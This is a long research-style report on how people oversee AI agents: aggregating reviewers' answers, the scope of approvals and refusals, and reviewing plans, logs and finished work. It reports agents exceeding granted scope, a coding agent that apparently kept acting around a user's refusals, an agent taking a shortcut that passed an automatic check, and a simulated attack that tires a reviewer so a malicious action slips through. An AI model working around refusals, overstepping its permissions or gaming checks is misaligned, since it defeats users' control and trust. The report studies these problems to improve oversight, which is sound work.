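| 3–2 | 44% | 70% |

A 3–2 vote is no better evidence than one person's answer. If the software returns only "yes", the agent can't distinguish a 3–2 vote from a unanimous one.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

As in the twenty-step job, a missing fact or a wrong suggestion can mislead everyone who reads the same message. In the next table each person is still right 70% of the time, but some of their mistakes come from requests that mislead everyone:

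| Share of requests that mislead everyone | One person right | Majority of 5 right | Majority of 25 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 10% | 70% | 83% | 90% |
| 20% | 70% | 79% | 80% |
| 30% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

*Odds Law* (2026) proves a more general version. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of situations in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. A message can therefore mislead the majority without fooling everyone. If each person has a 40% chance of being right after reading it, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time.

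People often miss rare dangers, and a majority vote can make this worse. The testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If every command were equally hard to spot and the testers' mistakes were independent, a majority of five would stop only about 2%. Under the same assumptions, letting any one of the five block a command would stop 52%, but if each person also refused 3% of harmless requests, this rule would block 14% of those. A field experiment on labeling, *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), found that crowds mostly made fewer errors than individuals, but that error rates rose with crowd size in the two conditions with the most extreme shares of targets.

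Statisticians express the overlap between judges' mistakes as an effective number of votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven developers, which judged how 1,000 pairs of sentences were logically related. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, this would have been expected to happen less than once. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. People's errors overlapped less but weren't independent either. Kohli's comparison figures for human annotators range from 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three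 sets of questions.

Choosing people who would make different mistakes therefore helps more than adding people with the same blind spots. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes a 1992 finding by Ladha that a majority can gain accuracy when groups of voters tend to err in opposite directions, even if some of the voters are poorly informed. Before sending a file, an agent could ask one person who knows the client and another who can open the file, instead of five who see the same line of text.

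Sometimes only a minority of people know the fact needed to answer a question correctly. Prelec, Seung and McCoy devised a method in which people give their own answer and predict what others will say. The method picks the answer that is more popular than predicted, because people who know an uncommon fact expect to be outnumbered. It can't help if nobody knows the fact, but according to MIT News, it made 21.3% fewer errors than simple majority votes on questions such as state capitals and medical diagnoses.

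### Estimating how reliable each person is

A simple majority counts everyone equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing any of the right answers. They developed the method for medical records. Applied to permission prompts that several people have judged, it would work like this:

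1. Take the majority answer to each prompt as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each person's answers with those guesses. Estimate how often that person says "harmful" when the prompt is harmful and when it is harmless, and what share of all prompts are harmful.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability that each prompt is harmful, so that the answers of reliable people count for more.
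4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which the third step overrules a majority. In terms of prompts, suppose that 20% are harmful and that three reviewers have these records:

| Reviewer | Says "harmful" when it is harmful | Says "harmful" when it is harmless | Answer this time |
|---|---|---|---|
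| A | 75% | 40% | Harmful |
| B | 65% | 30% | Harmful |
| C | 90% | 20% | Harmless |

The method multiplies the share of prompts of each kind by the chance of getting these three answers:

harmful: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

harmless: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability that the prompt is harmful is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, although two of the three reviewers called it harmful. The probability is low partly because harmful prompts are uncommon here and partly because C, who disagreed with the other two, is the best judge. If half of all prompts were harmful, it would still be only 34%. The agent's owner might reasonably block a deletion that has an 11% chance of being harmful, but needs the probability, not just the majority vote, to make that choice.

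Dawid and Skene's method helps most when some people are very unreliable. In a simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), five people from a group of twelve labeled each item, and two of the twelve were wrong more often than right. A majority vote recovered 87.3% of the correct labels, while Dawid and Skene's method recovered 94.4%. When mediocre labelers replaced the two bad ones, the method's advantage shrank to between 3 and 3.5 percentage points.

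The method doesn't solve the problem of shared mistakes. If four of five reviewers regularly follow the same wrong suggestions, it treats their answers as correct and marks down the reviewer who resisted. In Kohli's tests, established methods of this kind closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. A newer method, *JABER* (2026), allows for both a correct answer and a shared bias as explanations of agreement as judgments come in.

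All of these methods also require each person to answer many questions that other people have answered too. A company with an approval team could collect these answers, but an agent with a single user can't.

### Planted test questions

A requester can also plant questions with known answers, often called gold questions. *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017), which used crowdworkers to check facts that software had extracted, describes two common methods. Workers can take a quiz of only test questions before they start paid work. Or each set of paid questions can contain one test, and if a worker fails it, the worker isn't paid for that set and the other answers in it are discarded. The paper recommends making 10% to 20% of the items tests. Some answers should be "yes" and some "no", to catch people who always press the same button.

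Half of the people who guess would pass a single yes-or-no test. If workers had to get at least eight of ten tests right, about 5% of guessers would pass, and about 7% of workers who are right 90% of the time would fail.

Test questions detect carelessness much better than they detect missing context. The translators who rejected nearly all the planted nonsense still missed faults that ran across several sentences. Test questions also need clear answers, so passing them is weak evidence of good judgment on doubtful cases. According to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), workers can learn to recognize tests when a requester reuses a small pool of them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) notes that workers can also collude to identify the tests. An agent that hires a stranger for one answer cannot plant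 enough tests to learn anything.

### What disagreement can mean

Suppose three of five employees say an agent can send a file to a client, and two say it cannot. The two may have misread the file name or taken "client" to include former clients. Or all five may understand the request and disagree about how much the firm should share. Going with the majority makes sense only if the two misunderstood the request.

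Asking again can help separate these causes. Careless mistakes tend to be random, so someone who made one may well answer differently the next time. If the question is ambiguous, the split should shrink once somebody defines "client". If people have different values, they will probably still disagree after the clarification, and the same people will probably take the same side on similar requests.

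Dawid and Skene's method assumes that each item has one true answer. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that this assumption is right when disagreement comes from error but wrong when the requester needs to know about the disagreement itself. The method would treat someone with unusual values like someone who makes a lot of mistakes. A majority vote has a similar weakness. If three of five colleagues want a steakhouse and the other two are vegetarians, the agent should report the split, or ask whoever is hosting the dinner, before it books a table.

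Agreement scores don't reliably measure accuracy either. Passonneau and Carpenter note that two people who share a bias will agree more often than they are right, and that accurate people can have low scores when nearly all items are of one kind. For example, if 5% of prompts are harmful and two reviewers are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, they agree on 82% of prompts. But they would agree on about 76% by chance, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.25, which most readers would take as a sign of poor work.

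### Answers that come from a language model

An answer from a person's account may not be that person's own judgment. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarize scientific abstracts. The researchers used keystroke data and a text classifier to estimate that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model. Summarizing is an unusually tempting task to hand to a model, and the researchers doubted that the figure applied to other work.

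Later measurements vary widely by platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave the same five-minute survey to about 50 people each on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who said they had used AI, or whose copying and pasting suggested it, which came to 8% on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Some of those flagged may not have used AI, or may have ticked the box for AI use at random. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of the answers may have come from people working together.

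The broadest evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau et al., 2026), which compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with their 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for an answer at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those AI-assisted submissions. The true rate could be higher, because three quarters of the workers also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers didn't have. The rate across Prolific could be lower, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly.

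Requesters can't easily tell when workers use language models. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, and 44 said they had noticed language model use. Sehgal and colleagues found that requesters paid for 99.6% of the submissions that involved ChatGPT, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came from tasks whose instructions clearly banned it. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, the form most of an agent's requests take. Prolific's optional detector checks only open-ended text.

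Attention checks catch people who use language models only by accident, because the models can pass the usual checks. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67% of the respondents suspected of using a model answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others. The researchers suspect that these respondents had a model answer the questions that required writing and clicked through the rest carelessly themselves.

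When people answer with a language model, the main danger for an agent is that their answers stop being an independent check on its own. Suppose an agent asks five strangers a question that each would answer correctly 70% of the time alone, and a language model is right just as often. If two of the five paste the question into that model and return the same answer, the majority's accuracy falls from 84% to 78%, the same as for three independent people. If three do so, the majority answer is always the model's, and it is right 70% of the time. The problem is worse if the agent runs on the same model and asks because it is unsure, since the model is then least likely to be right and the agent would get its own guess back recorded as a human verdict.

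At the 1% rate on Prolific, this would rarely affect a vote. Nobody has measured the rate among people agents hire through sites such as RentAHuman.

### What a yes covers

When an agent receives an answer, the agent or its software has to decide how far the answer extends. The office manager who approves deleting 412 records has agreed to one action on one database. If the agent stores the approval as "the user allows duplicates to be deleted", it may delete 5,000 billing records next month without asking.

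The best evidence on what people mean by an approval comes from *Let the Agent Do It?*, an October 2026 study by Larissa Salerno and colleagues. They interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents, then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, about 67% said they were less likely to allow a request that didn't match what they had asked for, and 81% said they were more likely to allow one with clear limits on what the agent could reach.

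An agent can therefore stay within its permissions and still do something its user never agreed to. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited a project's README, the file that introduces it to readers. In both cases the user had granted broad access for a narrow purpose, and the agent's software had recorded the access but not the purpose.

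People also give many approvals with little thought. In the study, 48% of respondents said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). About a third said they had become less careful over time. These figures support the study's warning against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference.

The study relies on volunteers' own accounts rather than records of what they did, and people probably overstate how careful they are. Software practitioners also understand commands better than most users do. So the study is better evidence of what people expect an approval to mean than of how often agents exceed it.

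A safer default would be to store each approval with the exact action, its target, the current run and an expiry date. GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex already distinguish a single approval from one that lasts for a session or longer. The agent could also state how it interpreted the approval ("I'll delete these 412 records and nothing else"), but this is a weak safeguard on its own. In Wu's experiment, most people did not notice when a page misreported their choice.

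### What a no covers

Refusals are ambiguous too. Suppose the manager refuses the deletion because there is no backup. The agent might then overwrite the 412 records with blank entries, which uses a different command but loses the same data. But if the manager objected only to deleting the 31 pairs with different phone numbers, a revised deletion would be what they wanted.

One of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which was running in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission. After a while the agent stopped asking and carried on. "It worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do," the interviewee said. This is one person's account, and the new route may have been harmless, but the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limits. Agents generally look for another route after a refusal, which is often useful, such as when they find a way to finish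 a task without opening a private file.

Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people say whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. For example, a user may want to stop an agent only from reading a password file, or from doing anything that requires the password. The prompt could offer "not this command" and "not by any route" as separate buttons. The choice should take a single tap, because Beck and colleagues found that people accepted more suggestions when they had to type a correction to reject one.

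The wider refusal is harder to enforce because software has to recognize every action that would produce the outcome, whereas it can block a named command by matching its text. The monitor behind the consent ledger does part of this by tracking which data went into each file. If a user ruled out sending raw invoice rows, the monitor could flag them in an email attachment, a shared folder or a renamed copy, provided it had recorded every step in between.

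## Reviewing plans, logs and finished work instead of single steps

It is hard to tell how far a yes or no extends, partly because each request covers so little. The office manager could instead approve the agent's whole plan before it starts, read the log of what it did, or inspect the finished database. Each shows more than the question "Delete 412 duplicate records?" does, but none shows everything in time. The agent writes the plan before it finds the 31 pairs with different phone numbers, so the plan can't include them. The log can include them, but the manager has to spot the right line. The finished database shows the result only after the records have been deleted.

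If narrow requests were the main cause of bad answers, people should do much better when they review whole plans, logs or finished work. The evidence so far is mixed. People do correct some plans and outputs, but they miss many errors even when they can see all the material, and they are often confident when they miss them.

### Approving a plan

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic suggests this may be because users look harder at plans, which is plausible, since a plan shows what the agent is trying to do and usually arrives before the work starts.

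But someone who reads plans and single steps equally closely could produce the same gap, because a plan contains many steps. Suppose a user objects to 3% of single steps and rejects any plan that contains such a step. If the objections are independent, the user will reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%, of sixteen-step plans.

People also reject plans because they want a different approach, which raises the rejection rate. Someone who sends back a first draft and accepts the second has rejected half the plans they saw. To test whether people read plans more closely than single-step prompts, an experimenter could plant the same harmful steps in both and compare the catch rates and false rejection rates.

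Approving a plan also helps only if the agent follows it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Several judged the finished work largely by the plan, which is much quicker to read than the code. One looked only at the plan and the result, and didn't care what the agent did in between. Another had learned not to let agents work unsupervised, because an agent could make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one.

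People can also improve a plan without learning when to trust it. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. Involving people in planning and execution helped repair faulty plans and fix mistakes. But it didn't align their trust with whether the outcome was right, possibly because wrong plans also looked plausible. Taking part was mentally demanding and made people less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks it made the plans worse.

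### Reading the log

A log should show any departure from the plan, but people have to find it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how well people do this, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent was Microsoft's Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser and shows its plan, actions and screenshots.

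In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They had to order a pizza, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could correct the agent as it worked, but the pizza order still went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, the recipe list in five of ten and the aquarium calculation in ten of twelve.

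Most of the errors were small and easy to overlook. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. Only two people realized that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which changes the price. In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the log that three items had been added to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

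People also found the logs long and repetitive, so for the second study the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand and asked people whether the agent's finished answers were correct. The first kind of summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps. The second was a short text with links to the evidence. The third was a specification, which listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum member wouldn't bring guests.

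When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 9 times out of 23 with the flowchart, 12 out of 23 with the linked text and 15 out of 23 with the specification. The tasks differed between the summaries, so easier tasks may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages that reasoning because it can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it read the wrong price.

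In the third study, 12 new participants judged answers with the ordinary log and with a redesigned display, which put the specification next to the log and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could browse the web and had about five minutes per answer.

| | Ordinary log | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
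| Right answers rejected, of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when catching a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the first two rows follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because people stopped rejecting correct answers. They still caught 54% of errors. They caught them about 40 seconds faster, though with so few cases the time difference could be chance.

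The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the ordinary log, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a company could have sent low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer. With the new display, people were equally sure in both cases, so that safeguard would not have worked. People accepted only 11 wrong answers with each display, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

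The green check marks may partly explain this. The researchers put one next to each requirement the agent had logged as met, even where the log was false, so an agent's mistake could appear as a check mark. People also tended to verify what was easy, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Each successful check could make them more confident even though it didn't test the part that was wrong. The consent ledger didn't mark requirements as met, which may be why it brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy.

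### Testing the finished work

Someone who has the finished work can test it without relying on the agent's account. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people do this. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's first attempt was correct in two tasks, visibly broken in two, and defective with no visible sign in two.

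Visibly broken code failed a set of compulsory tests, and a comment pointed to the problem. Silently defective code passed those tests but violated one of the written requirements or failed in an unusual case. Participants were told that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

People readily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.3 when they had fixed the defect and 4.1 when they hadn't, so it was almost useless for telling whether a defect remained.

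Few people simply accepted the test results. In most cases they checked further, but the checks often failed to produce evidence about the defect:

| How far people got | Cases, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

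(People fixed two more defects without going through all these stages.)

The largest drop comes between the first two rows. In 23 cases, people made only general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. One task shows why this often fails. The program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a cancelled charge would be relevant to the task but still give the right total. A test with a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would expose the fault, because the program would return $50 instead of zero.

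A test is useful only if faulty code is less likely to pass it than correct code:

odds of a defect after a pass = odds before × P(pass if defective) / P(pass if correct)

In this experiment, correct code and silently defective code both always passed the compulsory tests, so the fraction is 1 and passing didn't help tell them apart. Half of the code that passed on the agent's first attempt was defective. Running ten more tests of the same kind would leave the odds unchanged, though the person running them would probably feel increasingly certain. The refund test would have shown whether the code had that particular defect, because the faulty program couldn't pass it.

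After three tasks, participants learned how well their solutions had performed. They fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of them concerned the task's requirements, and they understood the results better. Their confidence hardly changed. Some of the improvement may have come from practice.

Programming skill seemed to help too. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference, so frequent use doesn't seem to teach people how to check them.

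A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so this evidence is merely suggestive. The defects also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so 39% isn't a general estimate of how many hidden errors people catch.

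### Watching and stepping in

A user could also let the agent work without asking and stop it if something looks wrong. Claude Code users seem to move towards this as they gain experience, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Users who had run fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%.

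More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds.)

Anthropic argues from this that experienced users still oversee agents, but in a different way. Approving each action becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Someone who watches the work can save their attention for the moments when it matters, provided they can see what is happening and redirect the agent. On this view, requiring people to approve every action would slow them down without necessarily making anything safer. The low catch rate of Anthropic's 1,053 testers supports the doubt that approvals add safety, but it doesn't show that watching works better.

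The interruption rate doesn't show that either, because nobody counted the harmful actions that users failed to stop. Many interruptions had nothing to do with danger. About 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those shares hold for experienced users too, those users stepped in to correct or inform the agent in only about 3% of turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data less favorably than Anthropic does, noting that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

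Other factors could also explain the rise. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each step. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start. Software is also unusually easy to supervise because people can run it before they release it, whereas they can't test a contract or a medical recommendation so quickly.

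The developers in the interviews rarely watched their agents at work, and most never looked at the agent's reasoning unless prompted. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Two found that correcting an agent partway through was unreliable, and one preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers skipped live monitoring because they gave their agents small tasks that were easy to review afterwards. People who leave an agent running for hours can't rely on its work being easy to review.

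### Gaps in each kind of oversight

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue against relying on a "human in the loop", whether that person approves steps or watches the work. In their view, the power to intervene does little good unless the person understands what the agent can do, can see what it is doing and has real control over it. They divide oversight into reviewing the work afterwards, monitoring it live and steering the agent in advance, and find gaps in all three. (Passi also worked on the interview study.)

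Reviewing agents' work afterwards can mean reading far too much material. In one cited case, a system of five agents had to work out which two of the cities where US presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the record ran to 7,230 words.

Checking only the result is quicker but can miss a bad method. At a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then combine the averages, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly was close to the group average, so the result passed the automatic check. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the steps. With a different fly, the same method could have given a badly wrong answer.

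People who monitor an agent live also face too much information, and they have limited time to judge it. Live monitoring works best when they know which signs to look for. In another task at the laboratory, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher checked a graph of the left and right legs, which should move in opposite directions as a fly walks. This check quickly exposes some mistakes, but the graph would still look normal if every label were off by one frame. An agent can make that error when it moves data between two programming languages, because one numbers video frames from zero and the other from one.

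Steering prevents some failures, but the user has to foresee them. The biologists disagreed about how much of the method to put in their instructions. The agent had to guess more of the method when they gave few details, but giving many meant doing part of the work they wanted to delegate and made it harder to tell whether the agent could have done it alone.

These cases come from one laboratory and don't show how often each failure happens, but they do show why permission to interrupt isn't enough. The scientists found the single-fly shortcut because they knew the accepted method and had time to review the steps. Passi and Singh therefore want the companies that build agents to make results easy to trace back to the steps behind them, and employers to give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop a run. Without these measures, they argue, users mainly serve to take the blame when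 something goes wrong.

### The work of checking

A plan, log or finished piece of work gives the reviewer many of the facts that a one-line request leaves out, but the reviewer still has to read it. The interviewed developers found agents' code harder to review than their own. One spent quite a while trying to understand a program just to make a change as small as a font size. When developers asked an agent to fix a mistake, it sometimes changed other parts too, so they felt they had to review everything again after each correction.

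When errors are rare, careful checking takes a lot of time for each error it might catch. In the programming experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Part of the difference must be time spent on the repair. But if careful checking added even three minutes to every task, and one task in twenty had a hidden defect, a person would spend an extra hour for each chance to catch one. That is worthwhile for a payment system, but probably not for a prototype that will be out of use within a week.

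Some of the shortcuts people use to save time make the confidence problem worse. Several of the interviewed developers treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although code with silent defects can also pass. One gave the same task to two agents and trusted the result more if they agreed, though both agents may make the same mistakes. Another released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

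Telling people what remains unchecked would probably help more than showing them another summary of success. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that software could show what a passed test establishes and highlight requirements that no test has covered. In the billing task, the line "No test includes a refund" would have directed people to the problem. The office manager would benefit from a line such as "Nobody has checked the 31 pairs with different phone numbers". The researchers haven't tested this idea, and it is weaker if the agent writes the list itself, because an agent that misunderstood a requirement may leave it off.

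## Deciding when to ask a person and when to use a model

Reviewing a single step, a plan or finished work takes a person's time, so an agent should ask only when the answer is likely to be worth that time. For permission prompts, a second AI model can review the action instead.

### What an answer is worth

To decide whether to ask, an agent can compare the loss it expects with and without an answer. It should ask if:

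L₀ − L₁ > c + h

L₀ is the expected loss if the agent takes its best option without asking. L₁ is the expected loss if it asks and follows the answer, allowing for wrong answers. c is the cost of the person's time, and h is the harm to later answers, for instance because the person reads the next prompt less carefully.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that deleting the 412 customer records would destroy data worth $2,000. If the records are harmless duplicates, leaving them in place would cost the firm $100 in extra work. Deleting without asking has an expected loss of $40 and leaving them has one of $98, so L₀ is $40. If the agent asks an office manager who catches 60% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 5% of harmless ones:

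L₁ = 0.02 × 0.4 × 2,000 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 100 = $20.90

The answer saves $19.10, and a minute of the manager's time might cost $1. If the interruption also lowers the manager's catch rate by half a percentage point on later requests that carry $600 of expected harm, the added harm, h, is $3. The net gain from asking is about $15, so the agent should ask.

Asking would instead lose money if the manager were as inattentive as Anthropic's 1,053 testers, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, and also refused 3% of harmless requests. It would then save $2.50 and cost $4.

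Higher stakes don't always favor asking either. If the data were worth $20,000, the expected loss would be $400 for deleting without asking, about $165 for following the careful manager's answer, and $98 for leaving the records alone. The agent should therefore leave them alone or make a backup first.

The formula counts only the value of the information in an answer. A firm may also require approval because it wants a person to take responsibility for the deletion, and the formula does not include that benefit.

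*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns a simpler version of this rule into a working method. The agent's language model lists what the user might want, with probabilities, and the possible answers to each question it could ask. It then calculates how much each question would improve its final choice on average, subtracts a fixed penalty per question, and acts once no question is worth asking. In tests that included guessing games, flight choices and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

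The method has no term for harm to later answers. It also relies on the model's own probabilities, so an agent that is wrongly certain the records are duplicates will calculate that asking has no value.

### A reviewer who tires

The harm to later answers is hard to measure. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, assumes that a reviewer is perfectly reliable for a certain number of reviews and then tires:

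r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action, ℓ is the number of reviews so far, and C is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches all dangerous actions at first, half of them by the fiftieth review, and 20% from the sixty-fifth onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, having labeled 83 of them as needing approval or a block. A guard, a program that used rules and an AI model to score each action's risk, sent the riskier ones to the simulated reviewer and allowed the rest. Turan then varied how many it sent:

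| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything was less safe at each capacity because the reviewer was already tired when many of the dangerous actions arrived. These results are simulated, not measured on people, and Turan says they follow directly from the assumed fatigue.

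They also depend on the guard identifying dangerous actions better than chance. Even an exhausted reviewer in this model stops a fifth of dangerous actions, so if the guard picked actions at random, sending more to the reviewer would always stop more dangerous ones. Extra reviews reduce the number stopped only when they are mostly of harmless actions that tire the reviewer before a dangerous one arrives.

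An attacker could deliberately overload the reviewer with routine actions. In Turan's simulation, a malicious action hidden behind 50 routine ones got past the reviewer 40% of the time when the guard sent 88% of routine actions for review. When the guard sent 26%, the attack didn't work until the attacker had added about 100 routine actions.

Real reviewers are less predictable. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. In Yan's study, participants who wrote standing rules saw fewer prompts but approved more overreach by the agent.

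Turan takes the idea of a tiring reviewer from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* by Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), who trained a system that accounts for how much work an expert has already done before sending them another case. The system outperformed methods that assume people never tire.

### Several agents and one person

A question can also hold up other agents that need the same person. In the October 2026 model by Wang and colleagues, the one with the coding agents that ask about time zones and coupons, an agent that lacks a fact can search for it, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. Each failed search makes the next one less promising:

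q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

If there is a 60% chance that the records contain the fact, and a 50% chance that one search finds it if it is there, the first search succeeds 30% of the time. If the first search fails, a second succeeds 21% of the time, and if that fails too, a third succeeds 14% of the time. The agent stops searching and asks sooner when interrupting the person is less disruptive. In one example, it asks immediately if a notification is no worse than one and a half periods of delay, but searches three times first if a notification is as bad as eight periods.

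An agent with other work to do may ask sooner than an idle one. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the records have a 50% chance of containing the answer, one search would settle whether they do, and the person is available half the time. An idle agent searches first and asks the person only if the search fails, which happens 50% of the time. An agent with one more step to finish asks at once and works while the person answers. If the person is away, it searches instead and withdraws the question if it finds the answer. The person answers 75% of the time under this plan, but it works better overall. Asking few questions is therefore weak evidence that an agent uses people's attention well.

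Which question a person should answer first depends on which other agents are waiting. Suppose one agent has an urgent question whose answer is probably in its records, and another has a less urgent question whose answer probably isn't. With only these two, the person should answer the urgent question first. If a third agent arrives with a question that only the person can answer, it can be better to answer the less urgent question first while the urgent agent searches its records. If the search succeeds, the person can go straight to the third question.

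Wang and colleagues propose a policy that weighs the delay each question would cause other agents. In 864 simulated sets of tasks, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of simple rules such as always asking. They also tested it with language models that chose suppliers and could ask a scripted person, who always answered correctly. When the person was rarely available and search costs were high, the policy's cost was 11% lower than that of a policy that ignored the other agents, but that setting had only ten sets of tasks and the reduction varied widely. Because every answer in the study is correct, the results are a better guide to questions about delivery times than to permission prompts.

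### Whether models ask when they should

In most agents, the language model decides whether to ask without calculating any of this. *DelegationBench* tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some background and a proposed action. The model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Many scenarios came in pairs that differed in one feature. In one pair, the user wants generated files cleared from a folder, and the agent proposes moving a thumbnail to the Trash in one scenario and deleting it permanently in the other.

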